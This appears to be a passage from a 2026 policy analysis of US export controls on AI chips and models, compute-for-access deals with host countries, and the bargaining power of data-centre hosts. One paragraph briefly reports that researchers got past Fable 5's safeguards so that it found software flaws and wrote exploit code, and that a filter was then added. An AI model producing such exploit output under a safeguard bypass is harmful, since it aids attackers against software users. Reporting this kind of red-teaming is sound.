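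The rule is far-reaching, but its legal basis is open to question. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the customer receives no chip, software or technology. It had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it explicit power over remote use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms that the bill had not become law by 18 November, and questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule without it. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

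The rule could also change, as BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale reads this unusual statement as a sign of disagreement within the government. If a court rejected the part about remote use, Washington could still require licences for physical shipments of chips, including the new ones operators need every few years.

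### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the most abrupt use of export law, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order at 5.21 pm Washington time on 12 June 2026. No shipment of chips was involved. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

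The order required a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that this included the company's own foreign employees. American citizens and lawful residents could legally have gone on using both models, although some accounts describe the order as a forced withdrawal of both rather than a ban on foreign users.

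According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models for every customer but kept its other models available.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several older models could produce the same results. It then trained an extra filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

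Access returned in stages. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos, but major questions remain*). On 30 June he removed the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company, without public notice, that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal argument weak. The Commerce Department cited a provision about military-intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order restricted foreigners everywhere. To justify restricting foreigners inside the United States, the department also had to treat access to a model as a "release" of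 technology, although someone who sends a prompt receives an answer and never sees the weights or source code.

The department could respond that many answers together reveal more than a single one. A rival can use them to train its own model to imitate the original, a technique called distillation. But export law doesn't treat giving a foreigner in America a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the code. Harvard Law Review argues that the same reasoning should apply to a model.

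Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also questioned the order, asking what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Another company sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later.

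The order depended on the user's nationality, so a Norwegian would have been cut off whether the model was running in Narvik or Indiana. Washington needed no authority over the data centre or its landlord, because it had authority over Anthropic. Any promise of model access that a host country negotiates would have to allow for another such order.

### Spreading American influence or giving away an asset

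American supporters of foreign sites argue that the sites tie other countries to American technology. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect that, without an American-led coalition, some middle powers would make their own arrangements with Beijing or form their own bloc. Foreign customers will also want some computing nearby, because of privacy laws or because uses such as industrial robots need fast responses.

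They also doubt that the United States can generate enough electricity alone. Its grid has about 1,250 GW of generating capacity, but by one estimate it added the equivalent of only about 50 GW of constant supply between 2000 and 2023. Epoch AI expects AI data centres worldwide to need more than 100 GW by 2030. Construction of American power plants has since accelerated, but it is unclear whether the new plants will open in time.

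The warning about China is less convincing for chips than for diplomacy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made at most 4 per cent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, and expect no more than 2 per cent in 2026. If Washington refused an ally, that ally could not soon fill a gigawatt campus with Chinese chips. The threat may become more serious if Chinese production grows, but for now it gives Washington little reason to accept poor security terms.

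The Center for a New American Security's work on the chip shortage supports a policy of conditional exports. When demand exceeds supply, Washington has more influence over where chips go, because a buyer who rejects its terms has few alternatives and the manufacturer can easily sell to someone else. The government could therefore approve foreign sites that protect model weights properly, check their customers and leave enough chips for American companies. It already sets similar conditions on customer checks and American supply when it considers H200 sales to China, so it would be odd to ask less of a partner receiving better chips.

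Washington can enforce its conditions only to the extent that it can check compliance. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities, but inspectors can't tell from counting chips whether an employee has copied a model. A licence can also last for years, during which the host country's politics may change.

The same shortage is an argument for building at home, because if chips are the limit, every chip in Abu Dhabi is one that an American site can't use. A domestic data centre is also beyond the reach of foreign courts and Iranian drones, and no host country can use it as leverage. Most security researchers don't go as far as President Trump, who threatened in November to tax companies that build abroad. Brookings, for instance, asks which work can go to which countries, and under what conditions.

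The case for keeping data centres in the United States is strongest for frontier training, because training clusters are few, slow to replace and hold unreleased models. The case is weaker for inference, which a developer can divide among sites in several treaty allies if it can protect the weights at each one. Keeping all inference in the United States would also make every foreign customer dependent on the American power grid and American politics.

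By the same reasoning, the Gulf should be the hardest place to justify building a very large cluster, because it combines physical danger with close ties to China. Yet four months after the attack on Amazon, Washington let approved buyers in the UAE obtain chips without a licence. The July rule cites the country's military partnership with the United States, its investment there and its export controls, which the rule describes as a regional model, but none of these would protect a data centre from a drone attack.

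The Gulf also has too little electricity to take over much of the work. Its states generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States and 1,900 in India. The planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year if it ran constantly at full power, more than 5 per cent of the Gulf states' 2023 output.

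## Can a host trade computing sites for access to AI models?

The June 2026 order showed that a country can host a data centre and still lose the use of the models inside it. Leicht's compute-for-access proposal would add a contract under which the country hosts about a gigawatt of data centres within one to two years in return for access parity, meaning the same models as American users get, at the same time and on the same terms. A host could plausibly win that promise for models on general sale, but access to restricted or military models depends more on Washington's trust than on hosting a data centre.

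### What the developer would promise

Leicht has described two versions of the exchange. In *Cut Off*, which followed Anthropic's restriction of its Mythos model in April 2026, the host supplies cheap or guaranteed electricity, and the developer guarantees that it will always provide frontier models. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded while the June order was in force, the host mainly offers speed, and the developer promises only access on par with the American commercial market.

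A developer can promise parity with American firms much more easily than permanent access, because it can withdraw a model from everyone without breaking the promise. Parity protects the host from falling behind those firms, but the host could still lose the model.

### Why a host might be served last

A software company can sell one more licence at almost no cost, so it wants customers everywhere. An AI developer needs chips to answer every request, and in a shortage the chips that serve a bank in Oslo can't also serve one in Ohio. Leicht concludes that being a large market protects a country less than it did with software. Greater efficiency doesn't remove the problem, because it cuts the cost of last year's capabilities while the newest ones have kept getting more expensive. American politicians might also want Americans served first, following the precedent of the GAIN Act, a proposal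 to give American buyers first refusal on American chips.

Developers also have security reasons to hold models back. A model that finds software flaws is useful to attackers too, so a developer may let defenders use it first. Developers may also limit foreign access to stop rivals from distilling the model. Leicht expects new models to go first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, most of them American, and then to companies that pass strict checks. Other users would wait months, and might only ever get the model through limited products such as chatbots.

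Part of this forecast came true quickly. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cites two people who said officials had begun choosing which companies could use the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. The White House told CNBC it does not approve private companies' releases. The White House's framework for new models was still unpublished in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it is unknown whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

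The harm from a short delay in access depends on how the model is used. Leicht acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that a few months' lead in finding a new material matters little if the product takes two years to reach the market. A delay of the same length could be serious in cyber defence. He expects the gap to matter more widely if AI speeds up research and manufacturing, because each improvement then helps produce the next.

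### Why a developer might agree

Developers badly want computing capacity. The Business Times' *Anthropic seals US$35 billion cloud-computing deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* lists agreements between Anthropic and four suppliers worth a combined $175 billion. These include renting xAI's Colossus cluster, which costs Anthropic $1.25 billion a month, according to Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*.

A developer gives up little by promising access in normal times, since it wants to sell to the host's companies anyway. The promise becomes hard to keep only when chips are short or the US government objects, which is also when the host needs it.

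How much a host can ask for depends on the size of the site. Leicht roughly estimates one major American developer's scheduled buildout at no less than 5 to 6 GW. A one-gigawatt site would be nearly a fifth of that, enough to influence how the developer treats a country. The 20 to 30 MW sites that Anthropic has discussed in the UK and the Nordic countries would each be about half of 1 per cent. A country with one such site has little bargaining power unless it negotiates jointly with other hosts. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists hosting, defence and model testing as areas for cooperation, but not joint bargaining with developers.

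Some hosts can offer developers a change in the law as well as speed. Australian copyright law effectively prevents the big developers from training models there, and Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for a limited exemption. Anthropic has not offered model access in return, but it says in The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI call for Australia to relax ban on training* that it is open to considering investment or other conditions that support Australian creators.

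### Three levels of parity

| Level | What the host's users get | What the host mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Models on general sale in the United States | A site the developer values |
| Restricted release | Early use of models open only to selected organisations | Companies that meet American security standards |
| Government and military | The models that American agencies use | Security agreements between governments, and often machines at home |

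Leicht considers commercial parity a reasonable request because the security case against it is weak. If any American company can buy a model without a strict background check, it is hard to argue that selling it to a British company is too dangerous.

The restricted level includes Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their software. In June 2026 Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries, according to *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), a page on Australian MP Kate Chaney's website. The Australian government was among them, three months before the announcement of Anthropic's first data centre lease in the country, so Australia got early access without hosting anything for Anthropic.

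A partner's weak security can also put other partners' access at risk. Leicht's interviewer cited a WIRED report that Washington imposed the June order partly because Anthropic had given Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials accused of having ties to China. Leicht replied that a host seeking this level of access would have to put forward companies that meet American standards on cybersecurity, general security and Chinese connections. If the companies meet those standards, he thinks hosting can help a little by giving someone in Washington a reason to argue for the ally.

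A badly protected data centre could instead hurt a host's chances of getting access, because the developer has to put model weights there. Leicht warns that many countries haven't begun to think about securing such sites. A government that wants restricted models might do better to spend its next billion on guards, vetting and secure hardware than on more capacity.

Armed forces need more than equal treatment. In Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026), Abigail Bradshaw, the head of Australia's cyberintelligence agency, says the agency already has the most advanced models available but relies entirely on a digital connection to the United States. She wants models hosted in Australia for resilience. The Defence Department's AI chief, Chris Crozier, went further, asking for the computing, software, data and decisions all to be in Australia so that nobody abroad can turn them off in a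 conflict.

The Pentagon's access is also an awkward benchmark. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that an appeals court ruling lets the Pentagon remove the company's products from its systems. An ally promised the same access could end up without Claude, Anthropic's model. A defence ministry would be safer asking for a named model on machines it controls, with a schedule for updates.

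Access at the upper two levels is more likely to come through alliance politics. In November the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan called for Australia to get priority access to the best American models, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. She based her argument on the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

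### What a contract would have to define

Suppose a host can open a 1 GW site a year sooner than the developer's next-best option. If the estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues for a 100 MW site scales up, that year is worth more than $5 billion over the site's life. But the host can't withdraw this benefit if the developer later breaks its promise of parity. It could instead charge the developer, say, $365 million a year for the site and waive the charge for every day on which the host's users have parity, so that breaking the promise would cost the developer $1 million a day.

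The terms below are an illustration and do not come from any real deal.

1. **Models.** The promise covers every model the developer sells to private customers in the United States, with the same features and safeguards. It excludes models in restricted release.
2. **Timing.** Sales open in the host country on the same day as in the United States. Time spent waiting for the host's own regulators doesn't count as delay.
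3. **Price.** The host's companies pay no more than private American customers buying similar amounts.
4. **Shortages.** The developer may limit use by the host's customers only in the same proportion as it limits American use. It also keeps 5 per cent of the site, or 50 MW, available to them at the normal price.
5. **US orders.** The developer may stop service as far as a binding American order requires. It must tell the host at once where the law allows, apply for a licence within five days, and restore service within two days of the order ending.
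6. **Remedy.** The daily charge applies whenever American customers have a model that the host's customers can't use, even if an order is the cause. After 90 days, the host may rent the 50 MW to someone else and run other models on it.

Defining the models in an access deal is difficult because a developer can sell one model in several forms. If a clause promised access to "the model" behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, the two sides would argue over which version it meant.

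The price clause also needs to specify which American price it means. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that American public bodies, from federal agencies to local governments, have received 40 per cent off Anthropic's usage prices since October. If a contract promised only "American prices", the host's ministries could demand the same discount, and Anthropic could reply that it had meant the commercial rate.

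Equal limits in a shortage may not protect the host either. If every customer can use only half as much as before, the host is treated equally, but its hospitals may still run short. The reserved 50 MW gives the hospitals a minimum supply.

Leicht would use the data centre itself as the remedy, because a developer that broke its promise would be left with an expensive building without power. But developers often rent their data centres. If Norway cut the power at Tydal, Anthropic would lose 133 MW of computing, while much of the money invested in the site would belong to Volta, Bitdeer and their lenders. If the host had guaranteed the building's debt, cutting the power could even trigger that guarantee. The daily charge avoids this only if the developer signs with the government directly, and in most existing deals it has signed only with a landlord or cloud company.

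### A promise from a company or from Washington

A contract with a developer is easier to get, because the developer needs capacity and can decide by itself to sell its models abroad. Leicht also distrusts deals with the US government because it can reopen them over unrelated disputes, as it did when it brought food standards into the technology deal with Britain.

A company's promise is also easier to enforce than a government's. If a developer chooses to favour American customers, the host can claim the agreed compensation, whereas it usually gets nothing if Washington abandons a memorandum. But a company can't promise to disobey a US export order, so such an order can make the contract useless without the company breaking it. Only the US government can promise not to issue one, and it could later go back on that promise.

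Leicht argues that the contract changes the politics in Washington. A developer with gigawatts of computing in allied countries has a reason to ask officials to exempt those countries, and so does Nvidia, whose chips are there. He thinks exemptions for close allies are not especially hard to get once someone influential wants one. Grimm likewise suggests that restrictions might become harder to impose once several companies host AI infrastructure in Europe.

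Anthropic has agreed to pay Nscale about $20 million a day for capacity in West Virginia, so a penalty of $1 million a day would be a minor expense. The company would worry far more about the risk of losing a gigawatt. To make developers lobby hard, the host would need a credible way to take capacity away in a long dispute.

It also matters which company does the lobbying. Leicht judged in June that Nvidia had far more influence with the administration than Anthropic did, though that was before Jensen Huang's downfall. A host would be safer with contracts with two or three developers, so its case doesn't depend on one company's standing. And since President Trump has threatened to tax American companies that build abroad, the administration may be unsympathetic to a developer asking for favours for its foreign sites.

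### The June order as a test

Leicht wants compute-for-access deals to protect allies against Washington letting American companies use a model while withholding it from allied countries. An obvious objection is that one letter from the Commerce Department cut off every foreign user of Fable 5. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that this was a "red herring". No American could use Fable either, so Britain had no less access than the United States, and a promise of equal access would not have been broken.

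He is right about what happened, but the order itself applied only to foreigners. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough. If developers build reliable checks, a similar order would cut off allied companies but not American ones, which is the case Leicht fears. Under the illustrative contract, such an order lasting 19 days would cost the developer $19 million, while the actual suspension would have cost it nothing.

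There is also little sign that Washington was ready to make exceptions for allies. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), from a partisan outlet, relayed a report on 16 June that they would get none. The administration lifted the whole order two weeks later, so the report is weak evidence of how Washington would treat allies in a longer dispute. No developer had a parity contract to defend at the time, so Leicht's theory of lobbying remains untested.

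Leicht himself argued in *The Moonshot*, written just after the order, that no economic incentive truly binds an administration this volatile. If he is right, access deals help protect allies against ordinary commercial and political pressure, but do little against a president determined to cut them off.

### Why nobody has signed one

No published agreement since July promises model parity. Britain came closest to a general bargain with its Data Centre Covenant, which HM Treasury published on 28 October. It offers to help data centres get power sooner if they pass five tests. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) summarises these as paying fair energy costs, investing locally, meeting environmental standards, creating jobs and strengthening security. The security test includes secure computing for the health service and other public bodies. None of the tests requires a developer to offer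 its models on the same terms as in America.

Australia is the most promising place to try such a trade. Australian officials told a parliamentary inquiry in September that they want to host frontier training to gain "access and influence" with the leading companies. Anthropic is considering Australia as a second location for training, according to Head Topics. Its proposed site in Queensland, the Western Downs Digital Park, would provide about 1.44 GW for computing equipment, more than Leicht's benchmark.

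But the known agreement in Queensland is a conditional lease between Anthropic's Australian subsidiary and a private consortium, as Exame's *Por que esse estado na Austrália disse não para um data center* (2026) reports. On 27 November the Queensland government blocked any decision on the site for 60 working days while it studies the effects on power, water and the local community. Because Queensland controls the planning decision but the federal government wants the models, the two would have to negotiate jointly to make the permit conditional on access.

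The federal parliament's AI committee has suggested considering whether large projects should reserve computing capacity for public-interest uses (Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026)). Such a rule would give Australian researchers computing capacity, but not necessarily access to Claude.

The lack of examples is weaker evidence against trading sites for access than it seems because, according to Leicht, most existing deals predate the worry about being cut off from AI models. He expects access to become part of negotiations over larger sites. His case will look much weaker if Australia, which has a gigawatt site and a willing tenant, also fails to secure a promise of access.

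### Whether open models would do

A host can download an open-weight model and keep it, so it doesn't need anyone to promise it access. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story published by Hindustan Times, reports that such models are gaining ground even with American companies because they perform well enough and are cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. If most of a country's businesses have needs like Airbnb's, equal access to frontier models is worth less than Leicht assumes.

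Open models are a poorer substitute where the best model matters, as in cyber defence, and Leicht puts them about a generation behind. Their supply is also uncertain. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, developers who want open weights now turn to Chinese companies by default, while American releases are voluntary and irregular. Chinese companies may also become more restrictive. Tunguz, in *The great segmentation*, writes that Z.ai has put conditions on its most capable open model for companies with very large hosting revenues.

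Even so, open models strengthen the host's bargaining position. A host that can run a decent open model on reserved machines is harmed less if it loses access to the provider's models, so it can insist on better terms. The right to run other models on the 50 MW in the illustrative contract could therefore be worth more than the daily charge.

### Other ways to secure access

A country can buy access without hosting anything. Leicht sees three dangers for a buyer, each with its own remedy. The buyer can guard against rising prices by designing its systems so that it can switch suppliers, and against shortages by using several providers with data centres in different places. It can prepare for a complete cut-off by keeping in reserve secure machines for essential government work and a less capable allied model, such as one from France's Mistral. Ordinary subscriptions offer little of this protection,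 because developers can change their prices and products at will.

The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* recommends a similar course for Australia, arguing that the country can't build its way to self-sufficiency. It calls for permanent institutions to secure access to frontier models and identifies national assets that Australia could bargain with. A country can both buy access and host computing sites, and doing both gives it more to offer.

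Investing in AI companies does more to protect a country's income than its access to models. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, and the Australian firm Macquarie are financing new American data centres for Anthropic, which pays rent (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*). The investors earn a return, but the machines are under American jurisdiction. A 1 per cent stake in Anthropic would cost $14 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation that Head Topics reports for its planned flotation. An ordinary shareholder gets a vote and a share of any dividends, but no right to use the models.

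Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests that middle powers concentrate on robots and industrial AI, where American suppliers are less dominant. This would give a country something besides electricity that American developers want, though it wouldn't replace a frontier model.

The most independent course is to build a frontier model jointly. Leicht breaks down his rough estimate of $500 billion over four years like this:

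| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 3 million advanced chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to keep public support, such as help with energy bills | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

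The EU, Canada and Australia would be the most likely founders. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join at first, because each still hopes for a good bilateral deal with Washington. Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about talent. They found that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

Even this project would depend at first on American chips and coding agents. Leicht suggests that the coalition protect its access to them by threatening to withhold the European machines needed to make advanced chips. He argues that a cheaper project that stayed a few months behind the frontier wouldn't solve the problem, because a country could buy the best models if they were available, and its own weaker models would be little help if Washington restricted access.

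*The Future's Not Set*, a reply by the blogger guywj, praises the essay but warns that such a high price could become an excuse for doing nothing. Leicht prefers to try compute-for-access deals first. He told 80,000 Hours that he would change his mind if Washington blocked the deals or restricted chips for data centres in allied countries, provided governments were willing to pay. President Trump's November threat to stop American companies building abroad would meet the first condition if it became policy. Leicht expects the joint model to cost more by then, with the price rising by at least $100 billion for every six months of delay.

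## Who gains bargaining power once the site is built?

Before construction, a developer can choose among several host countries. Afterwards it has buildings and a grid connection that it can't take elsewhere, so a government that offered low taxes to win the project can raise them. Scholars of international business call this shift the obsolescing bargain. AI data centres only partly fit the theory, because their chips need replacing every few years and the US government has a say in who gets the new ones.

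### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, set out the theory of the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that the company is stronger at first because it can invest elsewhere and has skills that the host lacks. Once it has invested, the host government can use its assets as leverage. If the project proves very profitable, or local firms learn to do the same work, the government asks for more. It may raise taxes or, at the extreme, seize the business.

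Scholars used the theory to explain the wave of nationalisations in the 1970s, but even then some companies protected themselves. When Chile took over its American-owned copper mines in 1971, Kennecott, which had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, received nearly full compensation. Anaconda had no allies in Chile and received nothing.

The theory fit the evidence less well outside mining and oil. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and measured bargaining success by the share of each subsidiary that the parent company owned. He found that power did not generally shift to the host country. It could shift where the technology was mature, but where technology kept changing, it shifted very slowly, and the company could even grow stronger. Vernon had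 also allowed for companies gaining power. As Kobrin notes, oil companies regained some of their power when drilling moved into deep water, where it was harder to do without them.

A data centre partly resembles both kinds of business. Its building and grid connection are as fixed as a mine, but its chips come from one of the world's fastest-changing industries.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel argues in *AI Data Center Buildout*, a 2026 note to clients, that a host has more practical leverage after the money is spent than when it was competing for the project. A software business can move its staff, but a campus that depends on one grid connection, one water system and one tax arrangement generally can't move. The firm earns fees from such disputes, so it has an interest in making the risk sound serious. But many of its examples come from countries such as Spain, Germany and Canada, where investors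 expect stable rules.

Finland's electricity tax increase in July 2026 is a mild example of this. Google could pause its expansion there in protest but could not move its existing data centre.

### A bargaining example

Suppose a developer wants a 100 MW site, and its next-best option would open a year later. Before construction, the host can demand at most the cost of that delay, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues put at about $0.55 billion.

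Now suppose the developer has spent $1.5 billion on buildings and grid works that it can neither move nor sell. To leave, it would have to spend that sum again and accept the delay. The most the host can demand is now $2.05 billion. Spread over twelve years at the same 6 per cent discount rate, the maximum rises from about $65 million a year to about $245 million.

The sum excludes the chips because the developer could ship them to another site, though they would earn nothing in transit. The true ceiling could be higher, since a developer starting again from nothing would probably lose more than a year. It could also be lower, because a building with a working power connection is valuable. If the developer could sell it for $1 billion, the ceiling would fall to $1.05 billion.

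The host can't expect to get the whole amount, because it also loses if the site closes. Finland's tax increase comes to about €11 million a year for a site of this size, roughly a twentieth of the ceiling.

The ceiling also changes as the site ages:

| When the host makes its demand | What the developer loses by leaving | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction | A year's delay | $0.55 billion |
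| Just after opening | A year's delay and all the buildings and grid works | $2.05 billion |
| First chip replacement, after 4 years | Two-thirds of the buildings and grid works | $1.0 billion |
| Second chip replacement, after 8 years | One-third of the buildings and grid works | $0.5 billion |

The last two rows assume that the developer has another site ready in time, so it loses nothing to delay, and that the buildings lose their value evenly over twelve years. Real buildings last longer, so the ceiling would fall more slowly. Even so, the host's power peaks soon after the site opens and then declines, whereas in Vernon's theory it keeps growing.

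### What chip replacement does to the host's position

Steel mills and railway tracks lose their value over 40 to 45 years, according to Fortune (2026), while Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta write off their AI hardware over five or six years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a New Street Research estimate that this depreciation costs an operator about seven times as much each year as electricity.

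Companies disagree about how long the chips last. National Law Review reports that in 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers while Meta lengthened its own. The investor Michael Burry thinks two to three years is realistic, while Nvidia says its customers use four to six years. If Burry is right, a host's bargain would come up for review about twice as often as Nvidia's figures imply.

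Each time the chips need replacing, the developer decides again whether the country is worth the money. If it decides against the country, it can keep the old chips running while they are profitable and install the new ones in another country, without closing the site or announcing that it is leaving. The host is then left with a data centre that earns less every year. Eden and colleagues describe the same protection in manufacturing, where a company that keeps bringing new investment and technology gives the host a reason not to demand harsher terms.

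In a short dispute, however, fast-ageing chips help the host, because the developer never recovers the time they stand idle. A new 100 MW site can sell nearly $200 million of computing a month, so a government that cut off its electricity for three months could cost the developer almost $600 million in sales, more than the government could have demanded before construction. But the host's bargaining power weakens if the dispute lasts long enough for the developer to move.

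### Other limits on the host

The developer can move faster if the site runs inference, which is much easier than training to shift to another site. But when chips are scarce and every site is full, the developer has nowhere to send even inference, which makes the host's threat much stronger.

A government that seized the machines couldn't maintain them for long, because it would need American consent to buy new chips and the developer would stop updating the models. In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht considers whether a host could take its imported chips and switch sides between the United States and China. He calls this strategic suicide in ordinary times, but thinks two million high-end chips might matter in a real crisis between the two powers. A treaty ally that switched sides would risk its defence as well as its computing.

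Seizing a data centre, or even suddenly taxing it, also deters other investors. This matters most to a country that hopes to attract many more data centres, and less to one that has no prospect of a second.

Washington may take the company's side, even against an ally as close as Canada. Eden and colleagues recount that American oil companies defeated Canada's National Energy Program in the 1980s by moving rigs out of the country, cancelling investments and getting the US government to intervene.

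A host that has guaranteed the project's debt has a further reason not to press the tenant for more. If a new tax pushed the tenant into default, taxpayers would have to cover the lenders' losses, which could be $960 million on a guarantee of $2.4 billion. The tenant knows this, so it has less reason to believe the host's threats and may ask for more help. Britain is in this position on a smaller scale in Lanarkshire, where its guarantee is less likely to be called on if CoreWeave stays in business and keeps paying rent.

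### Could hosts have the power of an oil producer?

Leicht made the boldest claim for hosts' bargaining power in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, published in March 2026. He argued that if a group of countries could take 10 per cent of the world's inference capacity offline, prices would jump everywhere and other countries would suffer. OPEC members with single-digit shares of world oil have often resisted pressure from superpowers.

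Leicht's essay from the previous year gives several reasons for doubt. He thought a computing power might need a larger share of global supply than an oil power, because hosts have no equivalent of OPEC to coordinate them, or a smaller one, because nobody can stockpile inference. Almost no middle power was on course to reach either share. He estimated that the UAE might reach 5 to 10 per cent of global compute if everything went right, and it had far more freedom to build quickly than a European government. He also thought a host that openly restricted supply would lose its customers and the countries that sell it chips, though it might get away with claiming an energy shortage or prolonging repairs.

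The two essays conflict less than they seem to, because Leicht now assumes that American developers will use the machines. He writes that France switching off its own data centres would not matter to any global market, but losing Anthropic's inference would.

A one-tenth share of the world's AI compute is still a long way off. Epoch AI estimates that only about 18 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China, so a tenth of the world's total would be more than half of what all those countries received. Epoch AI also expects AI data centres to need over 100 GW by 2030. A tenth would then be more than 10 GW, over twice the size of the planned Abu Dhabi campus.

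A host also gains less than an oil producer from cutting supply. When Saudi Arabia pumps less oil, it earns more on each barrel it still sells and keeps the rest in the ground for later. A host that switches off an American-owned data centre has nothing to sell at the higher price and loses tax revenue, while the idle chips lose value. The comparison with oil producers therefore fits a host that owns its machines and rents them out, as the UAE set out to do, better than it fits Norway.

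A threat against a single developer is more realistic. A gigawatt is around 1 per cent of the computing capacity Epoch AI expects in 2030, but it could be a large part of one company's capacity. That company would have good reason to settle even if world prices hardly moved.

### The developer and its own government

The developer also has to bargain with Washington. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how hard that can be, even for a company whose technology the government wants.

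Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to cut ties with it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) notes that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries.

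Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, later pointed out that the government had been inconsistent, because it was ready to declare Anthropic's technology vital to the country's defence just before it called the company a danger. On 27 August she ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

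A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The one before Judge Lin required a hostile motive, but the appeals court held that under the other it was enough for the Pentagon to reasonably fear that Claude might refuse to work during an operation. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, though ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling doesn't cover the rest of the government.

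Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

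### Would foreign sites have helped Anthropic?

Soon after the dispute broke out, some Europeans suggested inviting Anthropic to move to Europe. Leicht thought this was impossible and that even making the offer would do harm. Anthropic was about to get around a million chips from a single Amazon project in the United States, while the EU's whole public supercomputing programme had about 57,000. If the company had tried to leave, the US government could have restricted its use of American data centres and its purchases of chips. Anthropic also planned to sell shares in New York, and moving would have delayed the sale.

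Leicht argued that an offer from Europe would give Anthropic no leverage, because the administration knew the company couldn't leave. The offer would help the administration portray Anthropic as disloyal, and Anthropic would have to reject it publicly.

He wanted American developers to place a sizeable minority of their computing in allied countries over time. Hosts would have to present this to the US government as buying American technology, and let it limit what moved abroad. A developer with such sites could keep working there if its own government became hostile to it.

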